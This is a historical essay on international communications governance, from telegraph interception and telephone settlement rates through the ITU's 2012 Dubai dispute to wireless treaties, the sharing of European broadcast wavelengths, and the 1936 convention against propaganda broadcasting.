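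The most famous interception of the war was of a government telegram, which the right to stop private messages did not cover. On 16 January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded message to his ambassador in Washington, to be forwarded to Mexico. He proposed that if the United States entered the war, Mexico should join Germany and recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Germany had no cable of its own to America, but the American government, hoping to encourage peace talks, had been letting German diplomats use its diplomatic telegraph, which ran through London. Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking section, copied the message and decoded part of it.

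Britain could not reveal the Zimmermann telegram without revealing that it was reading a neutral country's cables. British agents therefore obtained a second copy in Mexico City, where the telegraph office had received the version forwarded from Washington. This copy gave Britain a cover story, and it was in an older code that Room 40 could read more fully. Britain gave the text to the American ambassador in late February 1917. American newspapers printed it on 1 March, and Congress declared war on 6 April. Germany's decision to sink neutral ships on sight had already brought the two countries close to war, so the telegram was one cause among several.

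Of the four tests of a control regime, the telegraph treaties did worst on the one for military use. The rules for carrying messages survived the First World War, and the Berne office kept working through it, but the promise of secrecy had almost no effect. Under the peace settlement of 1919, the victors took Germany's overseas cables and divided them among themselves.

Cables can also be damaged without a declared war. In November 2024 two telecommunications cables in the Baltic failed within about a day, and suspicion fell on a Chinese bulk carrier, the *Yi Peng 3*. That Christmas, Finland boarded the tanker *Eagle S* after damage to a power cable to Estonia and several telecommunications cables. NATO began extra Baltic patrols in January 2025. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against three *Eagle S* officers because it had no jurisdiction over them. Article VIII would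 have produced much the same outcome in 1884. Broadband Breakfast's *ITU Secretary-General* (2026) reports that submarine cables carry more than 90 percent of international internet traffic, and that the ITU has set up an advisory body to monitor risks, shorten repair times and diversify routes. In November 2026 the ITU's members agreed at Doha to promote cable resilience through shared practice, technical assistance and research, according to IT-Online. These efforts should reduce the harm from a broken cable, but they do little to increase the risk for whoever breaks one, especially if nobody can prove intent.

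### Dividing the money from telephone calls

The same union also developed rules for telephone calls. At its 1885 conference in Berlin, members agreed to charge international calls in units of five minutes and to limit callers to ten minutes if others were waiting. For most of the next century, a typical international call connected two monopolies. In Europe these were usually state-owned post offices. In the United States, AT&T, a regulated private company, filled much the same role.

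Telephone networks required closer cooperation than telegraph networks, because speech fades over long lines and one weak link ruins the whole call. From 1924 a committee of European telephone administrations recommended standards for international circuits. Its successors in the union developed the country codes still in use and the signals one exchange sends another to ring a number. The standards were mostly voluntary, but operators followed them because they could not otherwise complete their customers' calls. Western governments meanwhile used separate export controls to keep advanced telephone exchanges out of the Soviet bloc.

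Settling payments between operators was harder, and the solution was based on the 1865 accounts. Two operators agreed on an accounting rate, a notional price per minute for carrying a call from end to end, and normally split it equally. Each could charge its own customers whatever it liked. For example, if the accounting rate between countries A and B is $1 a minute, and customers make 10 million minutes of calls a year from A to B and 4 million from B to A, A's operator owes $5 million and B's owes $2 million. A's operator therefore pays B's the difference of $3 million.

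The rate hardly matters when calls flow equally in both directions, because the payments cancel. Otherwise, the country that receives more calls than it makes gains from keeping the rate high. Many developing countries earned badly needed foreign currency this way, and rates stayed far above the falling cost of carrying a call. By the mid-1990s American companies were paying over $5 billion a year more than they received. Competition among them worsened the problem, since a foreign monopoly could offer its traffic to whichever American company accepted the highest rate.

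Each country has a vote in the ITU, and most members would have lost money from a cut, so the ITU could not easily impose one. In 1997 the US Federal Communications Commission acted alone and capped what American companies could pay at 15 to 23 cents a minute, depending on the other country's income. Foreign operators and governments protested, and a group of them challenged the order in an American court and lost in 1999. A country that sends most of the calls can set the terms for other countries if it is willing to withhold payment. The common accounting system had worked while the monopolies had similar interests, but it offered no way to settle the dispute once their interests diverged.

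Britain privatised its telephone company in 1984, and the United States broke up AT&T's monopoly in the same year. At Melbourne in 1988, members of the International Telecommunication Union merged its telegraph and telephone rules into the International Telecommunication Regulations. Governments that wanted competition clashed with those that still ran monopolies, and they settled on a short treaty of general principles. The treaty kept the accounting system but allowed operators to make special arrangements outside it, as governments had been able to do since 1865.

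The commercial internet grew through that gap, since its operators negotiated private contracts for exchanging traffic and paid no accounting rates. In a statement attached to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), one participant, Hill, credits the special-arrangements article with making internet traffic and much other international traffic possible. But private networks might well have spread without an article permitting them, as long as the main governments did not object.

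### The Dubai conference of 2012

No treaty created a governing body for the internet. Engineers drew up its protocols in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone could join. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, ran the domain-name system under a contract with the US government. Supporters call this the multistakeholder model, because companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. Russia, China and some developing countries thought it privileged the United States and gave them little say.

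They also had practical grievances. Calls were moving from telephone networks to internet services, which reduced settlement payments, and spam and fraud crossed borders freely. When the ITU's members met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the 1988 regulations, some wanted to bring parts of the internet under the treaty. Russia, with China and several Arab states, circulated a proposal to recognise each state's right to manage internet names and numbers within its territory, then withdrew it. European telephone companies had campaigned for rules requiring senders of internet traffic to pay the network that delivered it.

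ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* lists 151 member states, almost 1,600 delegates and 1,275 proposals. Delegates removed detailed provisions on the exchange of traffic from the treaty and put a milder version in a separate, non-binding resolution. Under the final articles, governments should try to keep networks secure and to limit "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", a phrase used because delegates could not agree on the word "spam". To reassure those who feared censorship, delegates added that the regulations did not address the content of telecommunications.

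The last dispute was over a sentence in the preamble. After delegates accepted a reference to governments' human rights obligations, some asked to add a right of all states to access international telecommunication services. The proposal appealed to governments such as those of Iran and Sudan because American sanctions had cut their citizens off from some online services. Opponents replied that human rights belong to individuals, not states. After a long debate, Iran called for a vote, and the conference adopted the sentence by 77 to 33.

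The American delegation announced that it would not sign the International Telecommunication Regulations negotiated in Dubai in 2012. Its head, Terry Kramer, objected to a treaty "inconsistent with the multi-stakeholder model of Internet governance" (LIRNEasia, *Who signed ITRs and who did not*, 2012). Britain, Australia and Canada were among the allies that also refused to sign, according to eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies*.

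On 14 December, 89 states signed the new regulations in Dubai and 55 did not. These figures omit seven delegations that attended, and the 55 include governments that said they only needed to consult their capitals. Speeches from the floor are a poor guide to who signed. Egypt is on LIRNEasia's list of countries that warned they could not sign, but ITU's official list includes it among the signatories, along with China, Russia and Brazil. According to ITU's *How many countries signed the treaty on the spot in Dubai?*, a signature only confirmed the text, and a state was not bound until it separately notified its consent. States that had not signed could accede at any time. The regulations took effect in January 2015 among states that had given notice.

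The treaty's text hardly seems to justify the rupture. Its clauses on security and spam required governments only to "endeavour", and its clause on content ruled out the interpretation critics feared most. Both sides were looking ahead. The governments that refused to sign expected the vague article on spam to become the starting point for the next negotiation, because filtering spam requires inspecting messages. Many of the signatories wanted to establish that governments could collectively make rules for the internet.

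Neither outcome in Dubai would have changed what a government could censor at home. China had been blocking foreign websites for more than a decade. Any ITU member could already invoke its right to stop private messages that broke its laws, a right that the United States and its allies had accepted by ratifying the ITU constitution. Western delegations were thus alarmed partly by a kind of state control that their governments had long accepted for other networks. The Dubai dispute was about authority over the parts of the internet that all countries share, such as addresses, protocols and the terms on which networks connect.

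### The dispute since Dubai

The American government ended its contract with ICANN in October 2016, and a broader group of companies, engineers, governments and users took over supervising its technical functions. This removed the best argument against American privilege, although ICANN remained a Californian corporation under American law. The change did not satisfy governments that wanted states to make the decisions.

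Two versions of the treaty remain in force. States that have accepted the 2012 text apply it with one another, and the 1988 text governs their relations with other states. Between 2017 and 2026, three successive ITU expert groups held a total of sixteen meetings to consider what to do. The last group completed its report in January 2026 without agreeing on a way forward.

The members disagreed about whether anybody used the regulations. According to the report, some surveyed the operators in their region and found no examples, while others found operators citing the regulations in commercial contracts. Both findings may be true, since business practices may differ between regions. Most international operators probably depend on commercial contracts, which would explain why the split that looked dramatic in 2012 has not interrupted calls. Some members nonetheless want a revised treaty to cover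 artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and satellite constellations. Their opponents consider a treaty too rigid for technologies that change so fast.

The Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly former Soviet states, argues for another conference. In its statement to the expert group, it complains that richer countries write technology agreements that others cannot join, then block work on a common agreement in the ITU. It argues that countries that want new rules should be free to write them without binding the rest. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) lists three options for the members at Doha that November: suspend the discussions, reconvene the group, or call a conference to revise or even annul the regulations.

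The complaint about closed agreements has some merit. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the IETF's work, opposed a new conference in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) because it might revive the split of 2012 and lead to treaty rules on matters that technical bodies handle better. It also opposed moves to make senders of internet traffic pay, an idea that had persisted after its defeat in Dubai. A treaty on carriage rules among willing states alone would be feasible, but it would give its members little if the networks their citizens most want to reach stayed outside.

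The multistakeholder side has done better at the United Nations. On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a text that reaffirmed the multistakeholder model and gave permanent status to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion meeting that began in 2006. Afnic, the registry for French internet domains, describes the text as reflecting many remaining disagreements. The forum cannot make binding decisions, so governments that want binding ones gave up little by agreeing.

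Russia has also lost contests for ITU posts. In 2022 the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin defeated a Russian candidate for secretary-general by 139 votes to 25. In November 2026 Russia sought places on the ITU's Council and its radio board, and The Straits Times' *Russia hopes to reduce its isolation* reported Western diplomats' worries about Russia's growing influence over telecommunications policy. It won neither, according to Business News This Week. Russia probably lost more votes over the war in Ukraine than over its views on the internet, and China, which had also signed the 2012 treaty, kept its Council seat. IT-Online's list of priorities from Doha ranges from AI standards to radio for lunar exploration and does not mention a new conference on the regulations.

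## Wireless telegraphy and the military exemption, 1903 to 1932

In 1897 Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian inventor working in Britain, founded a company to sell wireless telegraphs. Ships were the obvious customers because cables could not reach them at sea, and *The Early British Radio Industry* (Pocock 1988) identifies the Royal Navy as the main one. Wireless also offered other governments a way to communicate without using Britain's cables. But unlike signals sent by cable, radio waves spread in every direction, so each new station could interfere with reception at existing ones.

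### How stations drown each other out

Early transmitters made their signals with electric sparks, which spread energy over a wide band of wavelengths. Receivers were also crude and picked up strong signals on wavelengths other than the one they were tuned to. Received power falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a weak station nearby can drown out a powerful one far away. If a coast station is listening to a ship 200 km away, and a warship 2 km away calls its own fleet with a tenth of the ship's power, the warship's signal arrives 1,000 times stronger because it is 100 times closer (100² divided by 10).

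A ship's operator can get through by raising power, but that drowns out another operator, who then has the same reason to raise power. Choosing wavelengths is a coordination problem, while this contest in power is closer to a restraint problem. A government can license stations on its own soil, but it has no authority over foreign coast stations or foreign ships on the high seas. Present-day radio law calls the damage harmful interference. *General Principles of International Telecommunications Law* (2023) reprints the definition, which covers anything that endangers a safety service or "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" a service that is following the rules.

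Interference was already a nuisance within single countries. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, recounts that in 1906 the airwaves around Boston were so crowded that the navy had to deliver messages by torpedo boat to President Theodore Roosevelt, whose yacht lay off Cape Cod. Roosevelt asked an admiral for advice, and the admiral complained that Marconi stations in particular did not give way to official messages and broke in on them.

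### The Marconi Company's closed network

The Marconi Company leased its equipment to shipowners, and its coast stations refused messages from ships that used anyone else's. Each new coast station therefore increased the advantage of a Marconi set over a rival's. Lloyd's, the London shipping insurance market, agreed to use only Marconi equipment in its signal stations and to ignore ships with other systems. Marconi had overseen the building of 45 coast stations of ordinary power by 1903, according to an Italian naval officer who admired him.

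The company had a reasonable case. It had paid for the network, and its rivals wanted to use it without having built anything comparable. It also believed their equipment infringed its patents.

Germany had a rival system, Slaby-Arco, and a naval reason to dislike Marconi's policy of refusing messages from rival equipment. F. M. Barber, an American naval officer whom Howeth quotes, reported that the Germans were "wild over the Marconi monopoly", and thought it would be worse than Britain's monopoly of submarine cables. Early in 1902 the Kaiser's brother, Prince Henry, sailed home from the United States on the *Deutschland* and tried to send Roosevelt a message of thanks, but the Marconi station at Nantucket refused it because the ship carried Slaby-Arco equipment. The Kaiser told his government to seek international control of wireless, and it invited the other powers to a conference.

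### Berlin, 1903

Nine states sent delegations to Berlin in August 1903: Austria, Britain, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Russia, Spain and the United States. The minutes, which G. R. Neilson of the Eastern Telegraph Company translated as *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), show broad agreement that coast stations should accept messages from any ship. Britain and Italy objected. Italy's contract with Marconi required it to keep his equipment secret, and its delegates proposed that everyone temporarily adopt a single system, arguing that different systems worked together badly. Britain's delegate, J. C. Lamb, said that his government had no legal power over messages that crossed its frontier. He suggested letting a company charge up to 50 percent more for messages from ships with rival equipment.

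The French delegate, Bordelongue, replied that a company turning away paying customers was presumably trying to protect its equipment sales. He added that governments should not create technical monopolies by treaty. Seven of the nine delegations signed a protocol along these lines, while Britain and Italy attached reservations.

The same protocol contained the first version of radio's military exemption. The German draft already excluded stations used only to communicate with warships. Captain H. L. Heath, the assistant director of British naval intelligence, wanted to exclude all naval and military stations and communications, and the Russians asked to add any other government station closed to the public. Most delegations wanted warships to follow the public rules when they exchanged messages with public coast stations, but Britain and the United States preferred to leave the question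 to a later conference. When delegates discussed stations that served only the armed forces, Bordelongue said the conference could not limit states' military interests, and the German chairman proposed leaving war out entirely.

The delegates disagreed about interference in peacetime. Germany proposed that military stations, like all others, should avoid disturbing their neighbours as far as possible. France, Spain, Italy, Hungary and Russia agreed. Heath refused, preferring separate arrangements between the governments concerned, and Lamb thought it unnecessary to bind states whose goodwill nobody doubted. The protocol kept the rule, and Britain entered a reservation against applying it to military stations.

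An Italian naval officer, Captain Bonomo del Casale, had explained why the rule mattered. He described two coast stations about 130 miles apart, with a squadron anchored beside one of them. If the warships signalled to each other with needless power, or on wavelengths near the public wavelength, that station could not read its messages. He proposed that warships assembled in port or manoeuvring near land should cut their power to a minimum. The delegates left the details to a later conference.

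### Berlin, 1906

The next conference was due in 1904, but requests for delay and the Russo-Japanese War postponed it until October 1906, when twenty-seven countries attended. By then the Wireless Telegraph Act of 1904 had given the British government the licensing powers that Lamb had said it lacked, but the Marconi contracts were still in place.

Article 3 of the new convention obliged coast stations and ships to exchange messages regardless of the equipment each used. The American ambassador, Tower (1906), reported in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* that Britain had the vote on it postponed until the end of the conference. The Americans feared that amendments to other articles would weaken Article 3 in the meantime. They announced that their navy was running eight different systems at once with satisfactory results, which undercut the claim that different systems could not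 work together. The conference adopted Article 3 unchanged.

To keep Britain and Italy in, the delegates allowed exceptions to the rule that stations must communicate regardless of the system used. Under the final protocol, a government could exempt particular coast stations if it opened others in the same region to everyone. Eighteen countries immediately declared that they would not use this right. Italy signed on condition that it need not ratify until its contracts with Marconi ran out or it could negotiate an earlier date. To avoid impeding scientific progress, the protocol also allowed new systems that were inherently unable to communicate with others, but it prohibited devices added solely to prevent communication.

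The Americans then asked for an equally firm duty for ships to exchange messages with one another. A British delegate promised to fight them "tooth and nail". Britain later offered to accept the duty for messages about saving life and property, but the Americans wanted it for all messages, and the conference sided with them. Because Britain could not sign such a clause without breaking its agreements with Marconi, the delegates put it in a supplementary agreement for separate signature. Twenty-one states signed, and Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not. The arrangement resembled the tariff exceptions that brought Russia into the telegraph treaty of 1865. The other members preferred to allow an exception rather than lose the country with the most ships.

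The detailed regulations, which Howeth reprints, included rules to limit interference. Coast stations open to the public had to use a wavelength of 300 or 600 metres for general traffic. They could also use other wavelengths up to 600 metres or above 1,600 metres, which left the range in between to navies and other users outside the public service. Ships could normally use no more than one kilowatt, and had to listen before calling. All ships in distress were to send the Morse signal now known as SOS. If a ship repeatedly broke the rules and its government did nothing, another government could tell its own coast stations to refuse the ship's messages.

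### What the exemption allowed

Article 21 left governments "their entire liberty" over naval and military installations, subject to two duties. They had to organise their stations, as far as possible, so as not to disturb others (Article 8), and give absolute priority to distress calls (Article 9). A military station that handled public messages also had to follow the public rules on transmission and rates.

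Article 7 widened this freedom by letting a government install extra devices at a public coast station for "special wireless communication" without publishing how they worked. A station that looked entirely civilian in the official list could therefore contain secret naval equipment, and no other member had a right to inspect it. The French text in the Navy Department's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907) is no narrower.

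The rules for wireless in wartime came from outside the Berlin radiotelegraph conference. On 24 September 1906, nine days before it opened, the Institut de Droit International, a private association of international jurists, adopted its *Régime de la télégraphie sans fil* (1906). The *Régime* declared that "L'air est libre" (the air is free), but allowed warring states to stop even neutral ships from transmitting within their zone of operations on the high seas. It had no legal force. The Hague conventions of 1907, which were binding on their parties, forbade warring states to set up wireless stations on neutral territory.

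### From the Titanic to the First World War

The United States had pushed hardest for the 1906 treaty, but wireless companies lobbied against it and the Senate did not approve it until April 1912. Britain, which had opposed the treaty, ratified it in 1908. The next year its Post Office bought the Marconi Company's coast stations in Britain, which largely ended the dispute there. In 1911 Marconi settled with its German rival Telefunken, and the two set up a joint firm to equip German merchant ships.

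On the night of 14 April 1912, the *Titanic* struck an iceberg. A nearby ship, the *Californian*, had tried to warn it of ice that evening, but the signal was so loud at close range that it interrupted the *Titanic*'s traffic with the coast, and the *Titanic*'s operator told the *Californian* to keep quiet. The *Californian*'s only operator went to bed a few minutes before the collision and heard none of the distress calls. The treaty required stations to answer any distress call they received, but it did not require ships to have anyone listening.

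*International Radio Telegraph Convention of Berlin* (1912) includes proposals that governments submitted before the London conference opened that June. Britain wanted the rules to make clear that coast stations were not responsible for distress calls they had not received. Russia wanted each state limited to one vote on military and political questions, since empires could claim up to six votes by counting their colonies. After the *Titanic* sank, delegates paid more attention to how long ships listened for signals. The new regulations classed ships by their hours of watch and required the middle class, which did not keep a constant watch, to listen for the first ten minutes of every hour. The main convention now required ships to exchange messages with each other, a duty Britain had not accepted in 1906. Naval and military stations kept their freedom on the same terms as before.

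The First World War began two years later, and governments closed private stations or took them over. They could do so because the wireless treaties had adopted the telegraph treaty's right to suspend service. Warships and merchant ships stayed silent for long periods, since an enemy with direction-finding equipment could locate any ship that transmitted. During its raid on the Cocos Islands, the German cruiser *Emden* tried to jam the wireless station's call for help. After its cables were cut, Germany relied on a powerful transmitter at Nauen, near Berlin, to reach America, where the navy of the still neutral United States censored the messages. The treaty members' conference planned for Washington in 1917 did not meet until 1927.

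### Washington and Madrid

By 1927 ships shared the radio spectrum with broadcasters, aircraft and amateurs. That year, delegates from almost eighty governments met in Washington and drew up a table that divided the usable spectrum among types of service rather than among countries. A government could still assign any frequency to any station, provided that the station did not interfere with another country's service. The delegates also agreed to phase out most spark transmitters, which reduced interference more than any rule on operators' conduct. Europe's broadcasters negotiated separate plans for their crowded bands. The Soviet Union was absent from the conference because the United States did not recognise its government.

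At Madrid in 1932, members merged the telegraph and radio treaties and gave the organisation its present name, the International Telecommunication Union. The Soviet Union and the United States both took part, but the United States accepted only the radio regulations, not those on telegraphs and telephones.

The military clause passed through each of these treaties with a change in 1927 that has lasted.

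| Text | Duties left on military stations |
|---|---|
| 1903 protocol, Article VII | Give priority to distress calls unless materially impossible; avoid interference as far as possible |
| 1906 and 1912 conventions, Article 21 | Give distress calls absolute priority; avoid interference as far as possible |
| 1927 convention, Article 22 | Follow the rules on distress, interference and frequencies, all so far as practicable |
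| 1932 convention, Article 39 | Much the same as in 1927 |
| Present ITU constitution, Article 48 | Much the same as in 1932 |

The change extended the duties to choosing frequencies but weakened the duty to help ships in distress, which had been absolute. ITU's *Collection of the basic texts adopted by the Plenipotentiary Conference* (2023) lists Article 48 under the title "Installations for National Defence Services".

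A century after Berlin, governments were disputing what counted as military. A 2022 ITU document describes the use of Article 48 of the ITU constitution to block checks on satellite networks, as well as alleged cases in which governments invoked it for frequencies that had no military use. The ITU's radio board held that invoking the article solely to block an investigation was incompatible with the constitution. Agerpres' *ITU 2022 resolution on military radio frequencies for national defence services* (2022) reports that members meeting in Bucharest that October adopted a resolution on handling such cases, because the radio regulations had no procedure for them.

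### Four tests and the price of agreement

The radio regime did well on membership. Every major naval power signed in 1906, and the later gaps closed (the United States was missing until 1912, and the Soviet Union in 1927). A state outside the treaty still had to share the airwaves with everyone else, so it had little to gain by staying out.

The treaties changed behaviour, though how much is uncertain. In 1902 a shore station could refuse a prince's telegram because of the make of his ship's transmitter, and by 1912 that policy had ended. The treaties put pressure on the Marconi company and on the governments that had contracts with it, but the Post Office's purchase and the Telefunken settlement also had commercial motives, and shipowners might eventually have forced the networks to connect anyway. The distress signal and the common calling wavelengths owe more to the treaties, because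 no company could have set them for everyone.

The regime deliberately covered little military use. The belligerents treated interference as a weapon throughout the four years of the First World War, but the regime's basic rules survived. Nobody had to renegotiate them in 1919, and ships went on using the same calling procedures.

In peacetime, the exemption seems to have been a reasonable concession. In 1903 Britain would not accept even a duty to avoid interference as far as possible, so a stricter rule might well have kept the world's largest navy out of the agreement. But the exemption was probably broader than necessary. Britain accepted that duty in 1906, and in 1927 governments agreed to bring military frequencies within the rules, at least as far as practicable. Bonomo del Casale's suggestion that warships reduce their transmitting power near land would have placed almost no burden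 on navies.

The exemption evaded the question of wartime use, and the chairman in 1903 was open about this. But it is hard to see what wartime rule could have held. Anyone with a receiver can hear jamming, so violations could be detected, but there was no effective penalty. A state already at war has little more to fear from an enemy it has jammed, and the regime's own sanction was to refuse the offender's messages, which its enemies would have done from the first day of the war.

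## Broadcasting and propaganda between the wars, 1925 to 1939

The wireless treaties governed messages that one operator sent to another. In the early 1920s stations also began to broadcast music and speech to anybody with a receiver, and their signals crossed borders. This caused two problems in Europe. Stations interfered with each other's reception, and a government could now speak to its neighbour's citizens at home, and no customs officer or telegraph clerk could stop the broadcast.

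Broadcasters reduced interference by sharing out wavelengths among themselves, and their plans mostly worked until the war. Governments promised not to use radio to stir up revolt, war or hatred, but the promises restrained almost none of the governments that were likely to do so.

### Sharing out the medium waves

The first stations broadcast on whatever wavelength suited them, according to Inventing Europe's *Chaos in the airwaves*. Neither the League of Nations nor the telegraph union wanted to write rules for such a new technology, so in April 1925 the broadcasters, most of them still private companies, founded the International Broadcasting Union in Geneva. Engineers met there that July to find wavelengths for 87 stations already on the air and 37 that would soon join them (Lommers 2012, *Europe*).

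Their plan covered wavelengths from 200 to 580 metres, which correspond to frequencies from 1,500 down to about 517 kilohertz (thousands of cycles per second). The engineers put neighbouring channels about 10 kilohertz apart because a music station's signal spreads several kilohertz to either side of its central frequency. That left room for 99 channels. The plan reserved 83 for exclusive use and had stations share the other 16.

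Dividing the channels among 29 countries raised the same distributional conflict as the two-country frequency game. The engineers tried to settle it with a formula based on population, area, and telegraph and telephone traffic, a rough measure of economic development. They gave traffic extra weight, which favoured countries that already had stations. Two of the leading engineers were Peter Eckersley of the BBC and Raymond Braillard, who had built Belgium's national service. Britain received two more wavelengths than the formula gave it, and Belgium received two instead of one. But Lommers finds signs that the plan also kept channels free for countries with no station yet, such as Albania and Greece, although Eckersley saw little point in leaving good wavelengths unused for years.

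The plan took effect in November 1926. It was not legally binding, but about 80 percent of European broadcasters followed it. Stations had reason to comply, because straying onto a neighbour's channel usually spoiled their own reception too. The engineers had also allotted wavelengths to countries rather than companies, so the post offices that licensed stations could apply the plan at home.

### The checking station in Brussels

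A station could depart from its assigned frequency under the plan without knowing it. When two stations transmit on nearly the same frequency, a receiver that picks up both produces a whistle whose pitch is the difference between the two frequencies. If one station transmits at 1,000 kilohertz and another drifts to 1,001, listeners hear a steady tone of 1,000 cycles per second. Ordinary commercial instruments were too inaccurate to prevent this, so the Union designed its own frequency indicator, correct to one or two parts in 10,000, which at 1,000 kilohertz means an error of at most 200 cycles per second. Eighty stations were using it in 1932, according to Inventing Europe's *The IBU monitoring station in Brussels*. Germany also sent out calibrated waves at regular times from its transmitter at Königs Wusterhausen so that other stations could check their equipment, according to the article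 *Broadcasting in Europe*.

By 1927 the Union had decided it also needed to monitor stations from a distance, and it opened a checking centre in Brussels under Braillard. The centre needed nobody's permission, because a radio signal keeps its frequency as it weakens with distance. An engineer in Brussels could tune to Warsaw or Madrid, compare the signal with a local standard and record the error. A station could not avoid being measured without also cutting off its listeners. In five years the centre made about 400,000 measurements, or about 220 a day.

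Verification has rarely been so easy, because the Brussels centre could measure a station's error from a distance. Inspectors who want to know a warship's tonnage or the contents of a germ laboratory usually have to get inside, and the owner can refuse. The centre could not, however, tell whether an error was deliberate or make anyone correct it.

The Union sent the results to all its members and to the national post offices. Lommers, in *Who owns the airwaves?*, credits these reports with helping to improve reception considerably, although embarrassment was the only penalty for ignoring them. The reports were probably enough for stations that had drifted off frequency by accident and wanted to know about it. They had less effect on the others. Braillard compared his committee to a doctor whose patient refuses the medicine, and complained that the troublemakers protested most loudly about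 interference.

As governments took over the stations, they also took control of the frequency plans. The Union's next plan, in 1928, narrowed the gap between many channels to 9 kilohertz to fit more in, but it failed to win acceptance, partly because no government officials had helped to write it. In 1929 governments adopted a revised version at Prague and recognised the Union as their technical adviser. With more participants, the argument over the formula resumed. Finland wanted more weight for area, and Czechoslovakia wanted more for the number of languages a country spoke. The Lucerne plan of 1933, which came into force in January 1934, was the first to legally bind governments.

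None of these plans stopped the growth in transmitting power. In 1926 Europe had 123 stations with a combined power of 116 kilowatts, an average of just under one kilowatt each. By 1939 it had 463 stations with 11,750 kilowatts, an average of about 25 kilowatts each. Broadcasters were competing in power, as ships' operators had before them. Radio Luxembourg, a commercial station that opened in 1933, used a long-wave frequency that no plan had assigned to it and broadcast advertising to listeners in several countries. It could ignore the plan profitably because its transmitter was strong enough to be heard over the others. The rule that a station harms itself by leaving its channel applies best to stations of roughly equal strength.

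Governments agreed on another frequency plan at Montreux in April 1939, but the war prevented it from taking effect. The Union moved its Brussels equipment to Switzerland in 1940 and returned it the next year at Germany's request, after which the German army used it to monitor Allied radio. Thirteen member countries stopped cooperating with the Union, which closed in 1950. European governments continued to plan frequencies together, and drew up a new plan at Copenhagen in 1948.

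### A radio truce in Upper Silesia

The Union also tried to limit what stations broadcast. In 1926 its members made a gentlemen's agreement not to broadcast anything offensive to another country. In 1933 its council condemned programmes systematically aimed at listeners in another country if that country's broadcasters had protested. This rule favoured the offended side, since any protest was enough. Hansard (1936) gives the text in a written answer by the British postmaster-general to a member of parliament who wanted a conference on propaganda.

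The agreement of 1926 faced its hardest test in Upper Silesia, which Germany and Poland had divided after the First World War, leaving many Germans on the Polish side of the border and many Poles on the German side. Lommers recounts that German listeners took offence in 1927 when a new Polish station at Katowice opened with the national opera *Halka*. In 1931 two clowns in a German circus broadcast made rude jokes about the Poles, and Warsaw protested officially. Programmes for a local anniversary soon afterwards made matters worse.

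On 31 March 1931 the two national broadcasting companies signed a truce. Each promised to do everything in its power to keep its programmes from harming good relations, and to avoid offending the national feelings of the other country's listeners. The negotiators, Heinrich Giesecke and Zygmunt Chamiec, had worked together in the Union for years, and both foreign ministries backed the result. But the companies accepted no responsibility for anything their own governments put on the air, and government broadcasts were the most likely to cause trouble. The exception resembled the freedom that the wireless treaties left to navies.

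The Union recommended the truce to its members as a model. But the Nazis took over German radio in 1933 and that August sent Giesecke, one of the men who had made the truce, to the concentration camp at Oranienburg. In January 1934 Hitler, who wanted Poland quiet for the time being, signed a declaration of non-aggression with Warsaw, and officials then reached an understanding to curb hostile press and radio coverage. Hitler renounced the declaration in April 1939, and the broadcasts against Poland resumed. On the night of 31 August, SS men posing as Poles seized the German station at Gleiwitz, in Upper Silesia, and read out a short anti-German message in Polish. Germany invaded Poland a few hours later.

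Other truces had more to do with diplomacy than with broadcasting. Lommers describes a bargain in which Britain would recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in return for an end to hostile Italian broadcasts to the Middle East. A government that agrees to stop propaganda as part of a larger deal can resume it when the deal loses its value.

### The convention of 1936

*The League of Nations and the Mass Media* (Nordenstreng and Seppä, 1986) traces the convention to a memorandum on "moral disarmament" that Poland submitted to the League in September 1931. Moral disarmament was the idea that states could not safely reduce their weapons unless they also reduced the hatred between their peoples. Poland suggested punishing people who wrote false reports and creating an international tribunal for journalists. Most governments were reluctant to regulate newspapers. Even Sweden, which proposed suppressing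 some propaganda during crises, insisted on preserving press freedom. The committee working on moral disarmament never finished its discussion of the press. Radio was easier to regulate because governments already owned many of the stations and licensed the rest.

The disarmament conference failed, but the work on radio continued, and the League of Nations called a conference on it in Geneva in September 1936. The League's *Final Act* (1936) lists 37 participating governments. Germany, Japan and the United States were not among them.

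Article 1 of the convention required each government to stop any broadcast from its territory that would incite people anywhere to acts against the internal order or security of a member's territory, which in practice meant calls to revolt. Article 2 banned incitement to war against another member, or to acts likely to lead to war. Article 3 restricted false statements and required stations to correct harmful errors as soon as possible, even those noticed only after the broadcast. Article 4 required stations to verify their news about international relations, especially in a crisis. Article 5 required each government to give the others, on request, information that would help their stations explain its country's way of life.

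These promises covered government stations as well as private ones, which Article 6 required governments to control through charters and licences. In that respect the convention went further than the wireless treaties and much further than the Silesian truce. Its weakness was the slow procedure for handling breaches. A member with a complaint had to try diplomacy first and then arbitration or the international court at The Hague. Members could agree beforehand to ask a League committee to help. The conference recommended that the committee report within six weeks, but even that would be too late to counter a broadcast calling for an uprising.

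Several governments wanted a faster remedy. Belgium declared that the convention did not affect any right it had to jam improper broadcasts. Spain, two months into a civil war, reserved the right to stop hostile propaganda by all possible means if the official procedure was too slow. The Soviet Union reserved the right to retaliate while a case was pending, and held that the convention created no formal obligations between members without diplomatic relations.

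Italy left the conference on 22 September, the day before the signing. In a letter, its delegate hoped the convention would gain as many members as possible but gave no reason for leaving. Italy probably left because the League's Assembly was deciding that week whether to seat the delegates of Ethiopia, which Italy had just conquered. Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936) reports that the Italians had taken a prominent part in the discussions and that Hungary also withheld its signature. Poland, which had started the process, attended but did not sign either.

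The United States objected on principle. Article 1 did not distinguish a government's own broadcasts from those of private speakers, and American stations were private. If the federal government had ordered a station to drop a political talk, it would have faced a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Communications Act of 1934 also gave the radio regulator no power to censor programmes.

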